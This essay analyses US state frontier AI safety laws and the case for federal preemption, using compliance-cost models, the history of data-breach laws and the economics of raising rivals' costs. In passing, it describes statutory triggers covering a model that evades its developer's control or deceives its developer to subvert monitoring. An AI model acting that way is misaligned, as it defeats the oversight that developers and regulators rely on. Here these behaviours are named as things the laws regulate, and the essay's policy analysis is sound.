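# Why AI developers may prefer one demanding national standard to many state rules

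## State AI safety laws and the question of federal preemption

In the United States, both Congress and the states can regulate artificial intelligence. Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a safety law for companies that train the most capable AI models. Congress has enacted nothing comparable, but its members have drafted several bills, and the most prominent would also override some of the states' rules. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption. Many of the companies covered by the state laws want it, and some of them are also asking for federal rules that impose real obligations.

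### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

The three state laws apply to frontier models, which they all define as foundation models (general-purpose models with broad training data, adaptable to many tasks) trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to do that many. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It becomes a "large" frontier developer, with heavier duties, once it and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the California law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

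The harm that these laws address is catastrophic risk, and the statutes define it narrowly. In the text of the California law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and the model has to have done one of the following:

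- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. These laws therefore do not cover most everyday complaints about AI. A hiring tool that discriminates or a chatbot that harms one child falls under other state statutes, and much of the argument over preemption is about whether a federal bill would override those too.

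### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, federal law prevails over state law that conflicts with it. Congress can displace state law expressly, by stating in a statute what the states may no longer regulate, and the main AI bills take this approach. Courts can also infer displacement, for instance where a company cannot obey both laws or where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room.

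A federal AI safety rule can be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules on the same matter. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious AI accidents within 15 days, while Illinois required a report within 72 hours. If the federal rule were a floor, Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline. If it were a ceiling, 15 days would become the only deadline in the country. Congress can soften a ceiling with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that the federal statute leaves in place. If the clause covered negligence and fraud laws, Illinois would still lose its deadline, but a person hurt in the accident could sue the developer under Illinois law.

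Two or three words can determine how much state law a federal ceiling preempts. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the wording Congress has used. A ban on state laws "relating to" a subject covers any law with a connection to that subject. A ban on laws that "expressly" regulate it, the wording of the federal statute on spam email, covers only those that name the subject. For wording between these extremes, courts tend to look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, federal law barred states from regulating the operation of slaughterhouses, and California had instead banned the sale of certain pork. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the sales ban because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". A state barred from regulating how companies develop AI models could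 expect the same result if it tried to regulate development through a rule about sales.

### Strictness and uniformity are separate questions

Public debate about preemption often confuses stringency, meaning how much a rule requires a firm to do or forgo, with uniformity, meaning how many versions of the rule exist. A patchwork is a set of state laws on one subject that differ enough to need separate compliance work, and those laws can be demanding or trivial.

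| | Uniform: one version | Varied: many versions |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | One demanding national rulebook, such as a federal ceiling with compulsory outside audits | Demanding state laws, each with its own tests, deadlines and auditors |
| **Lax** | A thin national disclosure rule that states may not add to, or no rule at all | Light state laws that differ in wording and paperwork |

The bottom-left cell includes null preemption, in which federal law removes state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Bullock says the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing".

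A federal floor raises the minimum that every firm must do, but states can still add their own differing rules on top. A federal ceiling removes that variation, and the strictness of the remaining rules depends entirely on what Congress puts into them. A company that asks for "one national standard" is therefore asking for uniformity without saying how strict the standard should be. A safety advocate and a company that wants to do as little as possible can both support the phrase until a bill sets out the requirements.

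Uniformity does not have to come from Washington either. States can copy one another, and on frontier AI they largely have.

### The three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Until then, according to Brookings, the governance of frontier AI rested mostly on voluntary commitments. SB 53 made several of these mandatory. Large frontier developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, mitigates that risk, protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft, and manages risks from using its own models internally. The company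 must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

A frontier developer that releases a new frontier model must issue a transparency report with basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in the report, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, including cases where loss of control of a model causes death or injury. They must also report when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Companies may not make materially false statements about these risks or retaliate against safety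 staff who report serious dangers to the authorities.

A company that breaks its own framework violates the statute, so its published promises have legal force. But the company also largely sets the standard the state will hold it to. Bullock points to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in "cursory and general terms". Though he approves of the law's light touch, the example suggests that SB 53 belongs nearer the lax row of the table than the strict one. The law requires disclosure but lets the developer decide how much safety is enough.

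New York and Illinois built on the same text. The main differences are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; rewritten 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
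| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership and contact filing | No | Every two years | Every year |

All three states require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and in each state the attorney general sues for the penalties. As of December 2026, only the California law is in force.

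Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amending act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one that follows California's law closely, often word for word. A few differences in wording may matter. New York requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, to administer the law. The office can issue regulations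 and consider further reporting requirements.

Illinois's main addition is an audit requirement. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year, from 2028, to check its compliance with the framework and disclosure duties. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor has a right to the unredacted documents and must report material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, calls the audit requirement a first for a state AI law.

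Bullock doubts that the audits will work well. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which rewards auditors who cause the least trouble, and the Illinois act gives no agency explicit power to set auditing standards or license the firms. He does not blame the drafting, because he thinks a state government lacks the capacity to run a technical auditing programme for companies based elsewhere and that a federal agency could do it better. Bullock wants a stricter rule, and his reasoning supports making it national.

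Each of the state laws lets a developer satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard, but only one that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. Illinois extends this option to the whole act, provided that the federal standard also requires comparable independent audits. California's SB 53 also overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state rather than its cities and counties.

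Law firms disagree about whether these three laws make a patchwork. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from Skadden, describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), from Crowell & Moring, concludes that the three states have created "essentially a national framework". The texts of the laws favour the second reading. Because they use identical definitions and cover nearly identical topics, one well-written safety framework could probably serve in all three states. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, and within 24 hours when the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, will meet the reporting deadlines of all three states. The laws differ mostly in their paperwork and in the audit that Illinois requires. The worry about a patchwork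 is more persuasive as a forecast. Bullock expects states to pass more ambitious laws from 2027 to 2029 as the risks become harder to deny. He considers the loss of those future laws the greatest drawback of preemption, though a developer may see it as the main benefit.

Congress has repeatedly considered preempting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). By November Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In December President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, and a week later New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). On 4 June 2026 Representatives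 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that paired federal safety duties with a three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By early August they had introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, and Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, urged Congress not to let a dispute over preemption stop it. A Senate draft that followed in September would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). More federal bills were still arriving in November 2026.

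Some frontier developers have asked for federal law that would bind them, sometimes on terms more demanding than SB 53. A company that simply disliked regulation would have preferred the moratorium considered in the summer of 2025, which would have removed state rules without adding federal ones.

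## When one strict rule costs a firm less than many different rules

A frontier developer may want a binding federal law because of compliance cost: managing the differences among many state laws can cost more than meeting one demanding law. Trade groups made this argument about data breaches in the 2000s and make it about AI now. It rests on five premises:

1. The firm operates in many states and cannot practically leave the strict ones.
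2. The states' rules differ enough that work done for one does not satisfy the next.
3. The extra work costs a lot compared with doing what the rules demand.
4. The firm cannot avoid the extra work by following the strictest rule everywhere.
5. The federal rule would replace the state rules and not simply join them.

Frontier developers sell access to their models over the internet in every state, so they easily meet the first condition. Whether the fifth holds depends on how Congress drafts the law. In 2015, when 47 states had their own data-breach laws, a retail trade association's spokesman complained that "adding a 48th or 52nd law on top of it doesn't accomplish much", as Roll Call's *Identity theft* (2015) reported. This is why firms that make the argument ask for a national standard that states can't exceed, rather than a minimum they can add to. Whether the remaining conditions hold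 is an empirical question that depends on how the state laws differ.

### Four kinds of difference

Duplicated paperwork is the least expensive burden of having different state rules. New York and Illinois both require large frontier developers to file ownership and contact details, at different intervals, but a developer can send much the same document to each. It still has to keep track of each state's requirements, and published summaries of them can differ. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for ordinary incident reports. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), updated in August, gives 72 hours, the deadline in the enacted law.

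Different definitions raise a firm's costs because lawyers have to decide case by case whether each state's law applies. *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting* (Bingisser, 2008) gives examples from state data breach laws. If a stranger with no bad intentions found a company's lost diskette, California still required the company to notify the people whose data were on it, while Connecticut did not if harm was unlikely. North Carolina counted fingerprints and a mother's maiden name as personal information, while most states used California's narrower list.

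Frontier AI law nearly developed the same problem. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing, while California used a revenue threshold. New York's bill was built around "critical harm", and California's around "catastrophic risk". CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, warned that these differences could create a "plethora of compliance questions". New York then adopted California's terms, but the amendments also made its law laxer. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, they removed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

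Conflicting duties are the most serious difference between state rules, because a firm that obeys one state breaks another's law, however much it spends. They are also rare. Taylor (2018) told a House committee that state breach laws "often contain conflicting provisions", but a company could handle most of the differences Bingisser lists by meeting the strictest state requirement on each point. The three frontier safety laws contain no obvious conflicts of this kind.

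The last kind is uncertainty about future laws, which can cost a firm money even when current laws match. A 2024 Colorado law required developers and users of AI systems to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature later postponed enforcement to June 2026. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, reports that xAI then sued in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the case against the state, a federal court blocked enforcement, and lawmakers advanced a narrower replacement. A company that had prepared early for the original law would have wasted much of the work.

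Federal action does not automatically remove this uncertainty. Jung notes that several agencies missed the deadlines in President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft would have displaced state law for only three years.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that n jurisdictions each have their own regime. Every separate regime costs the firm a fixed amount f, which covers legal analysis, forms, filings and tracking amendments. The firm also pays c to do what the rules demand, such as testing its models and protecting them from theft. It pays c only once, because one set of tests serves every state. Complying with n different lax rules then costs nf + c(lax), and complying with one strict rule costs f + c(strict). The firm prefers the strict rule when

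(n − 1)f > c(strict) − c(lax).

The left side is what the firm saves by avoiding separate regimes, and the right side is the extra cost of meeting the stricter rule. With ten jurisdictions, a strict rule that costs 10 and lax rules that cost 4 in total, the condition becomes 9f > 6. The firm therefore prefers the strict national rule if each separate regime adds more than about 0.67 to its costs. These figures could be in millions of dollars a year.

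| Situation | Cost to the firm | If f = 0.5 | If f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different lax rules | 10f + 4 | 9 | 14 |
| One strict national rule | f + 10 | 10.5 | 11 |
| Nine lax states and one strict one, with the same product everywhere | 10f + 10 | 15 | 20 |
| A strict federal floor on top of ten differing state rules | 11f + 10 | 15.5 | 21 |
| One lax national rule | f + 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

A single lax rule costs the firm less than a single strict one, however large f is. Compliance cost can therefore explain why a firm would accept a strict national rule in exchange for uniformity, but a firm that asked for strict rules when a lax national law was available would need some other motive.

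The third row describes a firm that cannot or chooses not to make a separate product for the strict state. It already spends 10 on substance because of that state's rule. A strict national rule on the same terms would add nothing to that cost and would remove nine regimes, so the firm gains whenever f is positive.

Uncertainty about future laws also favors one strict rule. Suppose all ten states are lax today, but each has an independent one-in-ten chance of adopting the strict rule. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. A firm that sells one product everywhere should then expect to spend about 7.9 on substance instead of 4, and the break-even value of f falls from 0.67 to about 0.23. The exact figure means little because states copy one another, so their decisions are not independent. But each additional state that can legislate raises the chance that at least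 one adopts the strict rule.

The model leaves out some factors that affect the case for one rule. The case would be stronger if ten lax rules required ten different kinds of test, because the firm would have to pay for all of them. If states copied each other's texts, f would shrink after the first state, and the case would be weaker.

### Following the strictest jurisdiction everywhere

The third row of the table describes what political scientists call the California effect, after the state whose strict car-emission standards influenced what manufacturers sold elsewhere. The law professor Anu Bradford calls the European Union's version the Brussels effect. Both require a market too large for firms to abandon and a product that is expensive to make in different versions. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects the laws of California, New York and Illinois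 to have a similar effect. He predicts that many frontier developers will meet the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR.

Some safety duties are much harder to split by jurisdiction than others. A developer cannot protect a model's weights from thieves for Californians only, and it has little reason to test a model for dangerous capabilities once for each state. But it can easily send an incident report to one state and not another, or release a product later in Europe than in the United States. Developers therefore tend to follow the strictest jurisdiction's rules for expensive work such as security and testing, while still filing separately in each jurisdiction.

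Europe already has a stricter regime than any American state. The EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out in detail how to meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last only for the most advanced models. Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the code, but according to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), those that sign can use it to show compliance with less administrative work and more legal certainty than by other methods.

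Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta said it would not sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the closest of the three to what American frontier safety laws cover. It therefore has to demonstrate compliance on copyright and transparency in other ways.

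According to CSIS's comparison, European rules cover more models, risks and harms than any state law. Their heaviest duties start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that around fifteen models fell between the two thresholds as of May 2026. The European code also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. It calls for outside evaluation of models, unless a similar model has already proved safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators.

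A federal law requiring a published safety framework, risk assessment and incident reports would add little of substance for a company that follows the code. Compulsory audits could add more. Dunne considers the Obernolte–Trahan draft more demanding than EU law on audits because it requires assessment by an independent body, whereas the EU generally lets manufacturers declare that their own products conform. He concedes that this comparison doesn't fit general-purpose models well.

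CSIS doubts that a Brussels effect explains the similarity between American and European AI rules, and points out that the American computing threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. Many of the same researchers, advocacy groups and companies took part in drafting on both sides of the Atlantic. CSIS also observes that the more modest state bills, which mirrored companies' existing practices, became law while the heavier ones failed. If that is right, a national version of these laws would cost leading developers little partly because their own practices shaped the laws.

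Signing a code is also weaker evidence than changing a product. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. For the other four, complying with a strict standard might cost much more than they spend now.

### How companies lived with fifty data-breach laws

Data-breach notification shows what happens when Congress does not set a single rule. California passed the first state law requiring companies to tell people when intruders obtained their personal data, and it took effect in 2003. Arkansas was the first to follow, in March 2005, and by October 2006, Bingisser reports, 36 states had such laws, most of them modelled on California's. Alabama and South Dakota were the last states to pass one, in 2018. Congress has still not passed a general federal law.

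The case that set off the wave also shows how easily a firm can limit some duties to the states that require them. In February 2005 ChoicePoint, which sold identity-verification services, announced that unauthorized users had gained access to people's personal information. The number affected was later estimated at 145,000. At first ChoicePoint notified only the 35,000 Californians whom the law covered. Thirty-eight state attorneys general wrote to demand that it notify everyone, and it did. Bingisser attributes the change to public relations, since the other states had no law to enforce. A firm can cheaply send customer letters to one state at a time, so here the California effect depended on political pressure.

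As more states passed data breach laws, companies found ways to manage the differences. According to Computerwoche's *Three more US states add laws on data breaches*, one California retail chain used its home state's law as a baseline and planned a grid of other states' requirements to check after a breach. When 46 states had such laws, an advisory on JD Supra suggested that companies aim for maximum compliance with the two strictest, California's and Massachusetts's. This is the strategy in the third row of the table, and companies that used it still had to maintain a grid of state requirements.

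State data breach laws have continued to vary. *Comparative Analysis of Data Breach Laws* (Hayes, 2020) found that the statutes looked alike but that their small differences added up. *US State Data Breach Notification Chart* (Dempsey, Saniuk-Heinig and colleagues) describes the laws as in effect a nationwide mandate, "but with variations that complicate compliance". As of January 2026, only 20 states set a numeric deadline for notifying consumers, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2026). California, whose vaguer wording most states had copied, switched to a 30-day deadline in 2025. Laws that start from the same text can diverge as states amend them, and the frontier AI laws could do the same.

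Business groups had been asking for a national breach law for nearly ten years when SC Media's *Unifying principle* described their campaign after the Target and Sony hacks. CIO's *Old arguments may bog down US data breach notification legislation* named two disputes that had helped stop Congress from passing one: whether it should preempt state laws, and how strict it should be, specifically whether companies should have to notify people when a breach was unlikely to harm them.

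In *Written Testimony of Laura Moy*, Moy (2015), a consumer advocate at the Open Technology Institute, explained that bills before Congress could have let companies stay silent about a data breach if they found no risk of financial harm. At the time, 33 states and the District of Columbia either required notice regardless of that risk or counted other harms too. Moy preferred a federal minimum that states could exceed, but if Congress did preempt the states, she wanted a trigger for notice as broad as the broadest state's. With that trigger, a company that already followed California and Massachusetts rules everywhere would have lost little and gained a single rule. No such bargain became law. Congress may have been unable to agree, but the dispute over triggers suggests that business wanted a laxer rule as well as a uniform one.

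### How large the AI patchwork is

Supporters of preemption usually cite the number of bills. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 bills and said states were going in "fifty different directions". In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) compared this claim with the laws that passed. States enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI-related bills introduced in 2025, and 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies. Of the 276 AI-related laws he examined from 2023 to 2025, 33 placed specific duties on developers or deployers, and they came from only 12 states. Many of the rest funded university programmes or governed the state's own use of AI. He concluded that the laws showed an emerging consensus rather than a confusing patchwork.

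The volume of state AI bills has not fallen. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counted more than 1,500 bills in 45 states in the 2026 session. By 1 July states had enacted 109 AI laws, slightly behind the previous year's pace, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026). Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported that lawmakers had turned to narrower laws after governors vetoed or derailed broad ones. Engine, which speaks for startups, objects mainly to inconsistency between states rather than to any single rule, because a startup may owe different duties in each state where it has users.

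That complaint is partly justified for products. Hayden counts ten chatbot laws in eight states by the end of 2025, and frontier developers that run consumer chatbots have to deal with them. The complaint is much weaker for frontier safety, where only three states have legislated. Dunne calls the three laws an "intentionally coordinated set", and KPMG suggests that they could become a "de facto" national standard without action by Congress. In the model, n is 3, and f is small for the second and third states because they reused California's definitions.

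Nobody seems to have published a measured cost of complying with these laws, and only California's is in force so far. The nearest substitute is in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, for which Rinehart (2025) asked several leading language models to read the New York bill and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. These are rough guesses about an earlier version of the bill, which included audits by outside firms and which New York later weakened. The method also gives inconsistent results. In AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, three language models estimated the first-year burden of a proposed federal reporting rule at 280, 380 and 1,140 hours, while the official figure was 333.

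Even the highest estimate of the duplicated work is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. If each of two further states required the full 2,810 hours, with none of the work done for California reused, the total would be 5,620 hours, or about three people's working time for a year. A developer that wanted only to avoid this duplication would accept very little extra stringency in a national standard, and probably only if it cost less than a thorough annual audit.

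### The coalition letters

R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (28 January 2026) made the compliance-cost argument to Congress. The signatories asked Congress to temporarily preempt certain state AI laws while it wrote a national framework. They argued that a patchwork of state laws raises compliance costs, which firms pass on to consumers, and that startups cannot absorb those costs the way large companies can. They also objected that a few states could set standards for the whole country.

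These complaints are in tension. If a few states set the national standard, companies follow one set of rules, and variety costs them little. The objection is then that Californians decide for everyone else, which is a serious concern about democratic accountability but not about paperwork. The argument about startups applies mainly to laws on chatbots or hiring tools, because the frontier safety laws impose their heaviest duties only on companies with large revenues.

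In late 2025, dozens of state attorneys general urged Congress not to block state AI laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). More than a hundred organizations later opposed the Obernolte–Trahan draft in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). They wrote that the few regulatory bills to pass were "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting" and that the feared patchwork of state laws "has not materialized", and they asked for a strong federal floor.

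The evidence on frontier safety favours the opponents, at least for now, but their letter does not address the possibility that states will diverge later, as they did on data breaches. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who considered most of the 2025 bills harmless, wrote in *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that a patchwork was beginning to form.

A ceiling limited to frontier safety would spare developers two sets of filings today. It would also protect them from the more ambitious state laws that Bullock expects. Developers would value that protection even if those laws were all identical.

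## How a costly rule can profit the firms that ask for it

A rule that raises every firm's costs can still leave some firms richer if it raises their competitors' costs by more. This effect, which economists call raising rivals' costs, is one explanation for why a firm would ask for a strict national rule when a lax one was available. Savings on compliance work cannot explain that choice.

An early version of the idea came from coal mining. In 1968 the economist Oliver Williamson analysed a court case, *Pennington*, in which a large coal producer had allegedly induced the miners' union to raise wages across the whole industry. The large producer used more machinery and less labour than the small mines did, so higher wages hurt the small mines more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, built a general model from examples of this kind and listed product standards and other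 government regulations among the tools a firm could use.

### How it differs from predatory pricing

A firm that practises predatory pricing sells below cost until its competitors give up, then raises its price to recover the losses. This is risky because the predator usually sells more than its competitors and so loses money faster, and it recovers the money only if they leave the market and nobody replaces them.

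Raising rivals' costs avoids most of these problems. A competitor with higher costs cuts its output right away, so the leading firm can raise its price or gain market share even if no rival leaves the market. The strategy may also cost the leading firm very little. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator". A standard written into law also tends to last, whereas a firm can quickly abandon a price war. Predatory pricing lowers prices for consumers for a while, but raising rivals' costs generally raises prices from the start.

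Higher costs for competitors do not prove wrongdoing, however. The law professor Wesley Liebeler made this point in *Exclusion and Efficiency*, which criticized a proposal to base an antitrust test on the theory of raising rivals' costs. Prices and rivals' costs also rise when products get better. Every property right raises somebody's costs too, since Ford can't use a General Motors plant without paying for it. Liebeler thought that courts should ask which firms' costs ought to rise. The same question applies to safety rules. A rule that makes firms pay to prevent harm will cost the most careless firms the most, and it could be a good rule even if their more careful competitors profit from it.

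### When the leading firm gains

The model has one large firm, the leader, and a group of small firms, the fringe, each too small to affect the market price. Let p be the price and a the strictness of the rule. Consumers buy D(p) units, the fringe supplies S(p, a), and the leader sells what is left:

x = D(p) − S(p, a)

A stricter rule raises marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, for the fringe of smaller firms that compete with the leader. The fringe then supplies less at any given price, which leaves more customers to the leader. Economists call the demand left to the leader its residual demand. The useful quantity is how much the leader can raise its price and still sell as much as before.

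If x stays the same, consumer demand and fringe supply must change by equal amounts. Write D_p and S_p for the change in each per unit of price, and ΔMC for the rise in the fringe's marginal cost. Fringe firms produce until marginal cost equals price. A cost rise of ΔMC therefore affects their output exactly as a price cut of ΔMC would, and the two changes are equal when

D_p Δp = S_p (Δp − ΔMC)

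which gives

Δp = ΔMC × S_p / (S_p − D_p)

This is easier to read in elasticities. Let e be the percentage fall in demand when the price rises by 1 percent, e_s the percentage rise in fringe supply, and s the leader's share of the market. Then

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + e / ((1 − s) e_s))

The leader's profit on each unit is the price minus its average cost, so the leader gains if the rule raises its average cost by less than Δp. Salop and Scheffman's condition also compares the leader's average cost with the fringe's marginal cost. The formula is exact only for small changes, and a leader that can also adjust its output may do somewhat better.

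Suppose the price is 100, consumers buy 100 units, and the leader sells 60 of them. A 1 percent price rise increases fringe supply by 1 percent. A new rule adds 9 to the fringe's cost per unit and 3 to the leader's.

| | Demand barely responds to price (e = 0.5) | Demand responds strongly (e = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Price rise the leader can obtain | 4 | 1.5 |
| Units consumers buy | 98 | 97 |
| Units the fringe sells | 38 | 37 |
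| Leader's profit on its 60 units | up 60 | down 90 |

The rule burdens the fringe three times as heavily as the leader in both markets, but it raises the leader's profit in one and lowers it in the other. The leader's profit falls where buyers can easily do without the product, because it cannot raise its price enough to cover its own smaller cost.

A bigger market share does not always increase the leader's gain from a costly rule. If the leader had 90 percent of the market and demand barely responded to price, the same cost rise of 9 would lift the price by only 1.5, because the fringe would make too few sales for its costs to matter much. Near-monopolists therefore gain little by burdening their existing small competitors and have more to gain from keeping new ones out.

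The usual result has exceptions. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), by the same two economists, shows that the leader may lower its price if the rule makes the fringe respond more sharply to price changes. If the leader instead raises its price far enough, the fringe can earn more than before. A rise in competitors' costs is therefore not enough to show that they lost money or that consumers paid more.

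### Whether the other firms can stop it

A firm that would profit from a rule still has to get it passed, and the firms that would lose can fight it. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, treated this as an auction in which each side spends on lobbying, lawsuits, reports and campaign contributions, up to what it stands to gain or lose. In one version, the rule passes only if the winners gain more than the losers lose, so total industry profit must rise.

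The leader in the example would lose this auction because it gains 60 from the rule, while the fringe loses about 195. The fringe pays 9 more per unit and recovers 4 through the higher price, so it loses 5 on each of about 39 units. The leader could outbid the fringe only if the rule cost it less than 0.75 per unit instead of 3. On these assumptions, a leader can win only if it can meet the rule at almost no cost, most likely because it already does what the rule requires.

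The leader's task is easier in practice because small firms and consumers have trouble organizing. Each small firm hopes the others will pay for the lobbying. Consumers have even more trouble. In the example they lose about 396, more than everyone else combined, but the 1984 paper assumes that they take no part in the fight, an assumption it calls extreme.

The paper also explains why keeping out newcomers is a "better buy" for a leading firm than restricting established rivals. An established rival will fight hard to keep selling because it has already paid for its factories and earns money from them, while a firm that has not yet entered has little to lose and will not spend much to defeat a rule. Yet output from a new competitor hurts the leader just as much as extra output from an old one.

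A costly rule can even raise the profits of every existing firm. This happens when it raises the cost of the industry's most expensive units by more than it raises average costs. The price rises with the cost of those units and total output falls, as it would if the firms had formed a cartel. United industry support for a costly rule therefore does not prove that the rule serves the public.

Salop and colleagues wrote that there was "little determinative empirical evidence" that rent seeking, the pursuit of profit through government favours, was the only explanation for laws on pollution or on food and drug safety. Such laws may correct a market failure, and both explanations can be true of the same law, since a rule may make consumers better off and also enrich some producers. Salop and colleagues offered their model as a way to rule out rent seeking when a rule could not plausibly raise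 rivals' costs and bring in monopoly profits. The model cannot settle whether rent seeking explains a rule that could have those effects.

### Rules that drive a firm out

Much of the cost of complying with a rule does not depend on how much a firm sells. A risk assessment costs about the same whether the product has a thousand users or a billion. Such a fixed cost does not change marginal cost, so in the model above it does not change the price. It matters when it makes a firm leave the market or decide not to enter.

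Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that a firm can profit from a rise in fixed costs even if its own costs rise as much as everyone else's. Suppose that only three firms are able to make a product. They compete in the way economists call Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the market sets the price. With a simple demand curve (price equals 12 minus total output) and no cost per unit, the results are:

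| Firms in the market | Price | Each firm's profit before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 36 |

Each of the three firms earns 9, pays a fixed cost of 5 and keeps 4. A new rule raises every firm's fixed cost by 4.5, to 9.5. The three firms can't all cover that, so one leaves. The other two now earn 16 each and keep 6.5, which is 2.5 more than before the rule, and consumers pay a third more. A survivor would gain even if the rule added 6 to its own fixed cost and only 4.5 to the others'. That gain could not happen in the earlier model, where the leader needs a cost advantage.

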